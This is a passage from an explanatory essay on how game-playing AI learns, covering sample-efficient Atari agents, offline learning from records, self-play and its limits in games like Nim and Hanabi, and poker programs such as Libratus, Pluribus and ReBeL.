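Another approach is to learn more from the same amount of play. The Atari 100k benchmark allows a program 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 video games. EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, was the first program to do as well as people within this limit. *EfficientZero*, an essay explaining how the program works, puts its median score at 116% of that of people who had also practised for about two hours. The previous best was about 41%. MuZero's main Atari results took about 50,000 times as much play, though its scores were far higher.

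An Atari score may stay the same for hundreds of frames, and a program that learns only from the score learns little from them. EfficientZero also learns to predict how its own network will represent the frames that follow, so it can learn even from frames without a reward. This technique came from an earlier program called SPR and gave EfficientZero its largest improvement. EfficientZero also returns to old frames and searches from them again with its improved network. Both techniques use more computing to learn more from each frame. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, describes computing power used this way as a substitute for data.

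Progress has continued since then. EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, raised the median to about 129% within the same two hours.

Many real tasks allow two hours of practice, but two hours of Atari provide an unusual amount of information. The player sees the result of most actions within seconds and can lose a life without consequences and start again. The benchmark also leaves out games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must do a great deal correctly before scoring at all. A company considering a merger faces a problem more like Montezuma's Revenge, since much has to go right before the merger pays off, and the company can't start again if it fails.

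### Learning from records

Hospitals, firms and governments can't replay the past, but they often have records of it. Learning a policy from records of past trials, without running new ones, is called *offline reinforcement learning*.

AlphaStar is good evidence that records can replace much practice. Vinyals and colleagues began with 971,000 recorded games by fairly strong players. An agent that only learned to imitate those players ranked above 84% of the people on the game's official ladder. In smaller experiments, an agent trained without human data scored 149, while one that made full use of it scored 1,540. On the same scale, a player that never acts scores 0 and the game's weakest built-in opponent scores 418. AlphaStar still needed 44 days of play against other agents to pass 99.8% of ranked players.

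OpenAI Five's training method was much worse at using old data. Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of play two or three times halved the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent the program from becoming competent. Even data a few minutes old slowed training considerably, because the program's policy had changed since the games were played. This hardly mattered in Dota, where new games arrived all the time, but it would be a serious problem for a hospital trying to train a program on ten years of records. Other algorithms tolerate old data better, including AlphaStar's, which used its data twice.

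Records of real decisions have a further problem, which is that people had reasons for what they did. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate of severely ill patients from 40% to 50%, and that of mildly ill patients from 80% to 90%. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe cases and 20 of 100 mild ones:

| | Severe cases recovering | Mild cases recovering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 40 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 58% |
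| Did not receive it | 8 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 72% |

The drug helps both groups, yet the patients who took it did worse overall. A program can correct for this if it has data on how ill each patient was. If the doctors judged severity by eye and didn't record it, the program can't, and a million more such records would only increase its statistical confidence in the wrong answer. Assigning the drug at random in a trial avoids the problem. Game records are less prone to it because a StarCraft replay contains nearly everything the player saw before choosing a move.

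### What pretraining can replace

People who try an unfamiliar Atari game already know that ladders are for climbing and that falling is usually bad. The essay on EfficientZero points out that they have spent years learning about the world, whereas the program started with random numbers. Large language models have a similar advantage. Before any trial and error, they learn to predict an enormous quantity of text, a stage called *pretraining*. If they can absorb what people have learned from trials, the time and money that new trials take may matter much less than the comparison with games suggests.

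Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of trials a program needs. Suppose a task takes ten steps, with ten options at each step and only one of them right. A program choosing at random succeeds once in ten billion attempts, so it has almost no chance of ever receiving a reward to learn from. If pretraining gives it an 80% chance of choosing correctly at each step, it succeeds about once in nine attempts (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. Text also provides more feedback than the result of a game, which is only a win, a draw or a loss. The program can predict each word in a document and check its prediction against the actual word.

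Video can help in the same way, though it often leaves out the actions. In 2022 OpenAI trained a Minecraft program on about 70,000 hours of video of people playing. To work out which keys the players had pressed, the researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours with the keys recorded, and trained a network on those recordings. After further reinforcement learning, the program made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts, while the same reinforcement learning from a random start achieved almost nothing.

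Robots can benefit too. In 2025 Meta pretrained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video, then trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Meta reported that arms in unfamiliar surroundings could then pick up new objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. That success rate is striking for so little robot data, but far too low for a factory. The task is also one that people perform in front of cameras every day.

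Imitation has a limit when the recorded examples do not include the best answer. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, note that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. In the research paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues add that even good expert data can limit how well a program performs. To test this, they trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted the moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

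A pretrained model can combine facts from separate documents and reach a conclusion that appears in none of them. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the conclusion, so the model can run many trials quickly and at little expense, as in games, and keep improving. But to check that an untested drug helps patients, someone has to give it to them and wait. A pretrained model might find a promising drug after considering twenty candidates instead of a thousand, and automated laboratories may speed up the early tests, but neither shortens the time a patient takes to recover.

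Researchers can use past records to run a trial with fewer patients. If those records established that the existing treatment works exactly 50% of the time, researchers could give everyone the new treatment, and they would need about 19,600 patients instead of 78,000 to detect a success rate of 51%. But if the new patients were slightly healthier than the earlier ones, their recovery rate might be a percentage point higher for that reason alone, and the researchers would wrongly credit the new treatment with the improvement.

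## Self-play and why the kind of game matters

In AlphaZero's self-play, one network chose the moves for both sides and learned from the positions in each finished game, so the program produced all its training data. The idea goes back to Samuel's checkers program. In the 1990s, as Quanta Magazine recounts, Gerald Tesauro of IBM used it to train a backgammon program to the level of human experts.

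An evenly matched opponent makes these games more informative. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, so the results don't show which of the beginner's moves were better. Someone who always wins learns equally little. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, using a language model that was learning three simple games. Against the fixed opponent, the model's win rate rose from 0% early in training to 62.5% near the end, and its progress levelled off once it had found strategies that exploited that opponent. In self-play, it won 51% or 52% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training, and it continued to improve.

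### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

Practice against a copy is useful only if it helps against someone else. In two-player zero-sum games it can, because of a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let x and y be the two players' strategies, which may include choosing at random, and let u(x, y) be the first player's average result. The *minimax theorem* states that if each player has a finite number of options,

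max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v.

The left side is the highest average the first player can guarantee, even against an opponent who knows x and chooses the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest average the opponent can hold the first player to. Because the two sides are equal, the game has a definite value, v. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In these games, a first player who uses any equilibrium strategy will average at least v against every opponent.

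In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0 and the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, this strategy wins, draws and loses equally often. Always playing paper would beat that opponent every time, but it would lose every game to someone who always plays scissors. The equilibrium strategy is therefore safe, but a player who uses it may win less often against a weak opponent. In chess and Go, v is also 0 if the players swap sides after each game. A program that reached an equilibrium by playing itself would not lose on average to any human, including one whose style it had never encountered.

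Self-play does not always reach an equilibrium. Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors program learns the best reply to the version before it. If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new version always beats the previous one, but the fourth is no better than the first.

One remedy is *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed around 1950. Each new version learns the best reply to the average of all the earlier ones. After one rock and one paper, the best reply is another paper, which beats rock and draws with paper. If each new version chooses between equally good replies by picking the move that the latest version did not play, the sequence begins rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper. An opponent facing a random choice among these ten versions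 does best with paper, which wins four times in ten and loses three, for an average gain of 0.1. After 100 versions, an opponent can gain at most 0.01 on average.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this average approaches an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The latest version is as predictable as the earlier ones, so a player who wants the guarantee has to use the average. Many poker programs use a related method, regret minimization.

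### Cycles in larger games

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) examines how much of this cycling occurs in games people actually play. A game is *transitive* if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C, which is not true of rock-paper-scissors. The paper proposes that popular games combine skill, which is transitive, with styles that counter one another. If height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that level, such a game is shaped like a spinning top. It is widest among mediocre strategies and narrows towards the best, where style matters less.

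The middle can be very wide. In noughts and crosses, 47 players could use their early moves as a code to tell each other who they are, then consult a table that lists who should win each pairing. The designated loser then loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle through all 47 players. In Go, each player can use half the board for signalling, which allows cycles of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play this way on purpose, but a program has at least that many ways to beat its predecessor without getting stronger.

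Czarnecki and colleagues looked for this shape in practice by building about 1,000 players for each game from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They then simulated learning. Each population started with the weakest players, and in each round the weakest available player that beat the population on average replaced its oldest member. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies, but populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost every popular game they tested.

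These results suggest why plain self-play was enough for AlphaZero. Search makes even a poorly trained program play fairly well, so it starts above much of the wide middle. The evidence is limited because even noughts and crosses has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, too many to test them all. Building the players from search programs may also have made it easier to find a clear ranking by skill.

The shape may also reflect which games people choose to play, because a game would not stay popular if practice didn't make people better at it. In Blotto, where two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields, the researchers found that the cycling groups grew larger as skill increased. In the disc game, an artificial example, no population was large enough to stop the cycling. A contest that nobody designed for enjoyment, such as a price war, might be more like Blotto or the disc game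 than like chess.

StarCraft II has many strategies that counter one another, and an agent that practises only against its latest rival can forget how to beat an older one. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained AlphaStar's 12 agents in a *league*. The three *main agents*, one for each of the game's playable races, were trained to beat every other player in the league. They played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and half against past members of the league, facing the hardest opponents more often. Most of the remaining games were against old rivals they could no longer beat. Three *main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole. An exploiter could help even if it was weak overall, because a main agent that lost to its crude early attack had to learn to stop it. The researchers regularly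 added frozen copies of the agents to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

Risi and Preuss (*From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond*, 2020) explain that self-play alone was not enough for AlphaStar because StarCraft allows so many strategies and people may play very differently from the program. An exact equilibrium strategy would be safe even against unfamiliar styles. AlphaStar fell short of such a strategy, and the league was a way of dealing with that.

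### More players and shared goals

The minimax guarantee disappears with a third player, even if the game is still zero-sum. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each secretly choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two collects a point from each of them. If all three toss coins, each averages 0 and nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob always chooses heads and Carol always chooses tails, Alice always matches one of them and loses a point every round. If Alice keeps tossing a coin, this is also an equilibrium, worth −1 to her instead of 0. Bob and Carol don't need to conspire to maintain it, because neither would gain by changing alone. Alice might learn to toss a coin through self-play, but that would not protect her against these opponents. Programs have nevertheless beaten professionals at six-player poker, so self-play can work without the guarantee.

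Shared goals cause a different problem. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Each arrangement is an equilibrium, but a driver who learned one will collide with a driver who learned the other. This mismatch can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because a strategy from one equilibrium is just as safe against a strategy from another.

Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players work together to lay out cards of each colour in order. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or number. Copies of a program that train together can develop a private code, in which, for example, a hint about red means "discard your oldest card". Risi and Preuss wrote that programs could play Hanabi as well as the best humans. But a program's high score with copies of itself is weak evidence of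 how well it plays with strangers. When Hengyuan Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs of a leading method in 2020, the average score fell from about 24 points out of 25 to less than 3.

Hu and colleagues proposed a method called *other-play* to discourage private codes. They illustrate it with two partners who must choose the same lever out of ten without communicating. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two programs from separate runs are likely to choose different levers and get nothing. Other-play shuffles the labels of the nine equivalent levers separately for each partner during training. Neither partner can then rely on any one of the nine, so the best choice is the lever worth 0.9.

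In Hanabi, the researchers shuffled the colours. With human partners, their program averaged about 16 points, while one trained by ordinary self-play averaged about 9. To use the method, designers must know which features are interchangeable. The colours in Hanabi clearly are, but it is much harder to tell which parts of a language or a business custom are.

### Nim

Nim is a two-player zero-sum game with exact rules, few moves and a clear winner, and a computer can play it as often as it likes. The players take turns to remove any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Mathematicians have known the perfect strategy since 1901. It involves writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the ones in each column:

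| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A player wins by leaving an even number of ones in every column after each move. Here, taking the whole heap of nine leaves 0, 2, 2 and 4 ones in the columns. Any reply changes a single heap, which makes the number of ones in at least one column odd. The first player can always make them all even again, and does so until they take the last counter.

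In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board started as above, and the larger boards added a heap of 11, then one of 13. Because the perfect strategy is known, they could check the network's outputs exactly.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Entries in the move list | How often the network correctly judged who was winning |
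|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 25 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 36 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 49 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

The seven-heap starting position has three winning moves. The network gave all the legal moves nearly equal probabilities, and more than four million rounds of search did not find a winning one. Even with five heaps, the program made serious mistakes. It gave the winning first move a 98% probability, but in a later position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave a 97% probability to taking eight from the last heap. The only winning move was to take seven, and four million rounds of search did not find it either.

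The programs nevertheless became better at beating their own earlier versions, though the seven-heap program made little progress after about 420 rounds of training. Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it can win from the usual starting position, and an *expert* if it can find the best move in any position. A program can become a champion by steering every game into positions it knows. Strong Go programs have similar gaps in their skill, and researchers have trained opponents that beat them by exploiting those gaps.

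Nim is hard for a network to learn because the winning rule depends on *parity*, whether a number is odd or even, and parity can't be estimated from part of the position. If one heap is hidden, the others may give no clue to who is winning. Half a chessboard usually does give a clue, since a player with an extra queen is probably ahead. A chess network can therefore learn a rough rule, which improves its search and so produces better games to learn from. In Nim there is no rough rule to start from. Weak players also often win from losing positions, so the network learns wrong answers from early games, and even a modest share of wrong answers can prevent it from learning parity.

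Two further experiments support this explanation. For the five-heap game, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table with a separate entry for every position. The program then found the best move about twice as often, but was no better at judging who was winning. They also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training.

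These results don't prove that self-play can't master Nim. The researchers used one type of network and suggest others that might suit the game better. They also ran their searches on eight processors, whereas AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 specialized chips. But seven-heap Nim has far fewer positions than chess, and a person can learn its perfect strategy from a paragraph, so a small game that people learn easily can still be hard for self-play. Exact rules, easily repeated trials and a clear win aren't enough if a network can't improve its strategy gradually.

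### Self-play without an opponent

Proving a theorem or folding a protein involves no opponent. Quanta Magazine suggested in 2018 that a program could try to beat its own best score instead. This gives it a harder target as it improves, but no new problems. Alternatively, one copy of a program could set problems for another.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a language model and short computer programs. The model proposes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. The model then works out one of the three from the other two, and the computer checks its answer. To reward the model for setting problems at a suitable level, the researchers measure the share of attempts that succeed, s. The reward is 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise. A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75, and one it solves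 in seven of eight gets 0.125. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the model can solve but rarely does, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

The name refers to the fact that this stage of training used no human-written problems, although it came after ordinary pretraining on human text and code. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, raised its average mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1 by practising on its own programming problems. Other models that had practised on programming problems chosen by people gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

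Liu and colleagues kept the opponent and looked for benefits outside the game. They used noughts and crosses, a tiny form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation. One network played both sides, but the player who moves first in noughts and crosses wins more often regardless of skill, so they compared each result with the average for that role in that game. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on general reasoning tests fell.

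With the correction, the gains depended heavily on the starting model:

| Method | Starting model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SPIRAL* | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| *SPIRAL* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| *SPIRAL* | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained to reason | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| *Absolute Zero* | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| *Absolute Zero* | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

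The two methods use different sets of tests, so only gains within the same method are comparable. It is impressive that training on three small games improved performance in mathematics at all. Liu and colleagues found that habits such as working through cases one by one appeared in both the games and the mathematics, though another language model classified these habits. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the first model's average only to 39.7, and practice against random opponents did not help.

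The large gains may still come mostly from making better use of abilities the models already had, which would explain why a model already trained to reason gained so little. *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, a 2026 paper on self-improving language models, cites research finding that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers mainly makes a model more likely to follow lines of reasoning it could already produce. The small gain for Llama in *Absolute Zero* is weaker evidence against self-play, because training on human-written problems raised the same model's average by only 4.5 points.

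Later work has found that progress often stops early. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports that one Qwen model stopped improving after the third of six rounds. That experiment trained the model to imitate a set of examples, so the examples limited what it could learn. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a failure in models that write their own problems. The problems look varied but require the same few skills. Training can also return to kinds of problem covered in earlier rounds, much as naive self-play returns to rock in rock-paper-scissors.

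In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by giving the model a third role, as a guide that scores each new problem. A problem scores well if it is natural and relevant to a target problem the model has not yet solved. They worked in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In fewer than 80 rounds, their method passed the level at which their best conventional reinforcement learning would have plateaued. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers had solved more problems than a model with 671 billion solved with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller model, because by then it had produced 6.3 million outputs in training directed at the target problems.

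## Poker and hidden information

AlphaZero's search gives each position a value that does not depend on how often the program would choose to reach it. This works in chess and Go, where both players see the whole board, but fails when players can hide information from each other.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win by or against scissors counts double. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Every move averages 0 points against that mixture. Rock, for example, loses 1 point to paper 40% of the time and wins 2 points from scissors 20% of the time. A program looking one move ahead would find three equally good moves and couldn't tell from their values how often to choose each. It might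 always play rock, and an opponent who noticed would always play paper.

Hidden cards add another difficulty, because what opponents can infer from a bet depends on what the player would have done with other cards. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm give the example of a player who bets only with the best possible hand. Opponents learn to fold whenever that player bets, so the best hand wins very little. To play it well, the player also has to decide how to play all the other hands they might have held.

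### A game with one bet

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing poker, and the pot, the money already on the table, holds $100. Alice's hand is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser, and only she knows which. She can check, which means betting nothing, and the players then compare hands. She can also bet $100. Bob can then fold, which gives Alice the pot, or call, which means matching her bet and comparing hands.

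Alice should always bet with a winning hand, since betting can only gain her money. With a losing hand, a bet is a bluff. Let b be the share of her bets that are bluffs. If Bob calls a bluff, he wins the pot and Alice's bet, $200 in all. If he calls a winning hand, he loses $100. Folding brings him nothing, so he is indifferent between calling and folding when

200b − 100(1 − b) = 0, which gives b = 1/3.

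If more than one third of Alice's bets are bluffs, Bob gains by calling every bet, and if fewer are, he gains by folding every time. She bets with all her winning hands, so she reaches one third by bluffing with half her losing hands.

The same reasoning determines how often Bob should call. A bluff wins Alice $100 if he folds and costs her $100 if he calls. If he calls with probability c, she is indifferent between bluffing and checking when

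100(1 − c) − 100c = 0, which gives c = 1/2.

For a bet of B into a pot of P, the share of bets that are bluffs should be B / (P + 2B), and Bob should call with frequency P / (P + B). Smaller bets should be bluffs less often. If the bet is half the pot, one bet in four should be a bluff, and Bob should call two thirds of the time.

Alice's average winnings show what the right frequency is worth:

| What Alice does with losing hands | If Bob always folds to a bet | If Bob always calls |
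|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | $50 | $100 |
| Bluffs half the time | $75 | $75 |
| Always bluffs | $100 | $50 |

Bluffing half the time guarantees her an average of $75 whatever Bob does. When Bob calls half the time, bluffing with a losing hand earns nothing on average, the same as checking. Bluffing still helps her because Bob can no longer fold every time she bets, so her winning hands earn more. A program that considered only the losing hand would rate bluffing and checking equally and could not find the right bluffing frequency.

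### Learning from regret

*Counterfactual regret minimization*, which researchers at the University of Alberta introduced in 2007, finds these frequencies through self-play. At each decision, the program keeps a running total for every action, known as its regret. The total measures how much better the action would have done than the program's own mixture of actions. The commonest way to turn regrets into a policy is *regret matching*:

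probability of action a = R⁺(a) / (the sum of R⁺ over all available actions),

where R⁺ is the regret if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If no regret is positive, every action gets the same probability.

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a version that simulates one hand at a time. The program deals the cards and picks one player to update. The other player chooses actions at random according to their current probabilities. Whenever the updating player must act, the program tries every action and follows each to the end of the hand. It averages the results, weighted by that player's current probabilities. It then adds each action's result, minus the average, to that action's regret. The players swap roles for the next hand.

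Suppose the program is updating Bob in the one-bet game. His regrets start at zero, so he calls half the time, and Alice bets in three hands running:

| Alice's hand | Result of folding | Result of calling | Bob's average | New regret for folding | New regret for calling | Bob's new chance of calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0 | +200 | +100 | −100 | +100 | 100% |
| Winning | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | +100 | 100% |
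| Winning | 0 | −100 | −100 | +100 | +100 | 50% |

One bet in three was a bluff, and Bob is back to calling half the time. If Alice had a winning hand again, his chance of calling would fall to 25%. Alice's probabilities change in the same way, so the players keep reacting to each other and their latest probabilities may never settle. As with fictitious play, the average of each player's probabilities over all the hands approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

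The program can make these updates only because its simulator knows both players' cards and can replay a hand.

### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

The main test for these methods was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards, the players share up to five face-up cards, and there are four rounds of betting. The game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for a program to visit them all.

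Early programs solved a smaller game instead, treating similar hands and similar bets as identical. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that four leading programs of this kind could be beaten by more than three big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per hand. Professionals consider a margin of 0.05 big blinds per hand sizable, and a player who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75.

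DeepStack, a program from Alberta and Prague, works out a new strategy for the current situation each time it has to act. It tracks how likely it would have been to reach that situation with each hand it might hold, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. Beyond a certain depth, a neural network's estimates replace the calculation. The network takes the probabilities of both players' possible hands and gives a separate value for every hand, whereas AlphaZero's gives one value for a position.

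Libratus starts with a rough strategy for the whole game and calculates a more detailed one when it reaches the later betting rounds. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that this is risky because the best strategy in one part of the game can depend on parts the players never reach. In one simplified game, the rough strategy alone would have lost 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand to an ideal opponent. When the program recalculated the final round on the assumption that the opponent had followed the rough strategy so far, the loss rose to 397 thousandths. A safer method reduced it to 10 by ensuring, to the extent that its estimates were accurate, that the new strategy gave the opponent no more with any hand than the rough one did. In another game, however, recalculating without this safeguard did better than the safer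 method.

At night during the match, Libratus also computed responses to bet sizes that its opponents often used but its rough strategy did not include. By looking for weaknesses, the professionals showed which ones to fix.

Pluribus played six-player hold'em. It looks a limited distance ahead, then assumes each player can continue with Pluribus's rough strategy or a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced plan, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, does badly because an opponent can switch to the continuation that best exploits it.

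| Program | Opponents | Hands | Average win, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 ± 40, adjusted for luck | Over 1.5 million processor-core hours and half a year on a graphics processor to create most of its training data |
| Libratus | 4 specialists in the two-player game | 120,000 | 147 | About 25 million core hours, half of them for experiments and evaluation |
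| Pluribus, one copy | 5 professionals at a time, from a group of 13 | 10,000 | 48, standard error 25, adjusted for luck | 12,400 core hours, or about $144, for its rough strategy |
| Pluribus, five copies | 2 professionals, separately | 10,000 | 32, standard error 15, adjusted for luck | The same |

Brown and Sandholm give the total for Libratus in their paper *Libratus*. About 6 million of those core hours went into the program's rough strategy, almost 500 times as many as Pluribus needed.

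Luck makes poker results hard to interpret. Even 80,000 hands may not be enough to separate two players of clearly different skill. The DeepStack and Pluribus researchers therefore used AIVAT, a technique that estimates and removes the effect of the cards and of the program's own random choices on each result. This reduced the margin of error on DeepStack's win from 220 to 40.

DeepStack won by the largest margin, but it faced the weakest test. Only 11 of the 33 professionals finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play, and Brown and Sandholm point out that they were not specialists in the two-player game. DeepStack beat ten of the 11 by a statistically significant amount. Libratus played specialists and beat each of them. If the hands were independent, the probability of a result that good by chance would be 0.0002. They were not entirely independent, because both sides adapted during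 the match, but Libratus's margin was nearly three times what professionals consider sizable.

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. In its matches against five people, a 95% interval for its win rate runs from about −1 to 97, which just includes zero. Brown and Sandholm report the win as significant (p = 0.028) because they used a one-sided test, which checks only whether the program was winning. In the other experiment, Pluribus won significantly against Darren Elias, who according to Carnegie Mellon University holds the record for World Poker Tour titles, but its lead over Chris Ferguson could have been luck. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which studies a game called Liar's Poker, notes that most players in hold'em fold during the first round of betting, so a large share of six-player hands become two-player contests. It is less clear, then, how Pluribus would do in a game where everyone stays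 involved.

### Searching over beliefs

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues found a way to make an AlphaZero-style search work with hidden cards. They imagine a game in which each player has one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. They then change the rules so that only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each card they might hold. The referee then picks an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone can use the announced probabilities and the chosen action to update, in the same way, the chance that each player holds each card.

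The best strategy is the same in both versions, but in the second no player knows anything the others don't. A position consists of the public actions so far and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. In a two-player zero-sum game, such a position has a definite value, unlike a position in the original game, so a program can search from it.

The resulting program, ReBeL, learns to evaluate these positions through self-play. Brown and colleagues prove that it approaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, and report that it beat a top professional at hold'em with less built-in knowledge of poker than earlier programs. In games without hidden information, it becomes much like AlphaZero. Their argument relies on the players knowing each other's strategies, so they had to add a way of playing against people, whose strategies are unknown.

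*Student of Games* (2021) uses one algorithm for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a mostly hidden fugitive. The algorithm beat the strongest openly available hold'em program and the leading Scotland Yard program, and played chess and Go at a strong level. Hidden information therefore doesn't require an entirely separate kind of AI, although it seemed to when poker and Go programs had little in common.

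These methods keep a probability for every set of cards a player might hold. That is practical in hold'em, where there are 1,326 possible private hands, but not in Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, which avoided this problem by learning a policy through self-play and playing without search. It reached the level of human experts. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it ranked third on Gravon, an online Stratego platform.

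Ataraxos, which has since beaten Niemeijer, brought back search by sampling the possibilities instead of listing them. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. Self-play made this possible because the program could check every guess against the real arrangement. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements, plays out its candidate moves for up to 40 turns, and averages the results. It then raises the probability of the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities.

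The researchers also had to prevent self-play from cycling through the same strategies, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Early in training, they strongly penalized the program for moving away from random play but let it change its policy in large steps. They then reduced both the penalty and the size of the steps. Training cost about one five-hundredth as much as DeepNash's.

Niemeijer had a fair chance to find weaknesses in the program, because he played the 20 games over three weeks and knew that it would not adapt to him. If the players had been evenly matched and the games independent, the probability of a result as one-sided as 15 wins to one would have been less than 0.03%. The games were not independent, since Niemeijer could change his approach, but Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

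AI now succeeds at games with hidden information beyond cards and board games. One is Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Their simulator can produce more than 40 million frames a second. Sokota and colleagues conclude that AI is now practical for many strategic problems with hidden information, if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

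### Is poker a bridge to the real world?

In its coverage of Pluribus, Fortune (2019) claimed that poker is much closer to most real decisions than chess or Go. The idea is as old as game theory. Moravčík and colleagues quote von Neumann as saying that "real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". Brown, who worked on Libratus, Pluribus and ReBeL, told Quanta Magazine that most real strategic interactions involve hidden information and that most AI researchers had neglected it.

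Security provides good evidence for the claim. Guards who always patrol at the same time are as easy to exploit as a player who always plays rock. In 2007 police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at random. It calculates their frequencies from a game between the police and an attacker who can watch them. ARMOR applies the same principle as Alice's bluffs, though it does not use the poker programs' algorithms. Moravčík and colleagues also cite research that applied earlier poker methods to defending strategic resources and recommending medical treatment.

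Brown and Sandholm list negotiation, pricing, finance, cybersecurity and military planning as possible uses of the poker methods. They have a financial interest in these uses, since they own shares in companies with exclusive licences to their code. One of these companies, Strategy Robot, won a US Army contract worth up to $10 million in 2018, though this shows only that the Army expected the methods to help.

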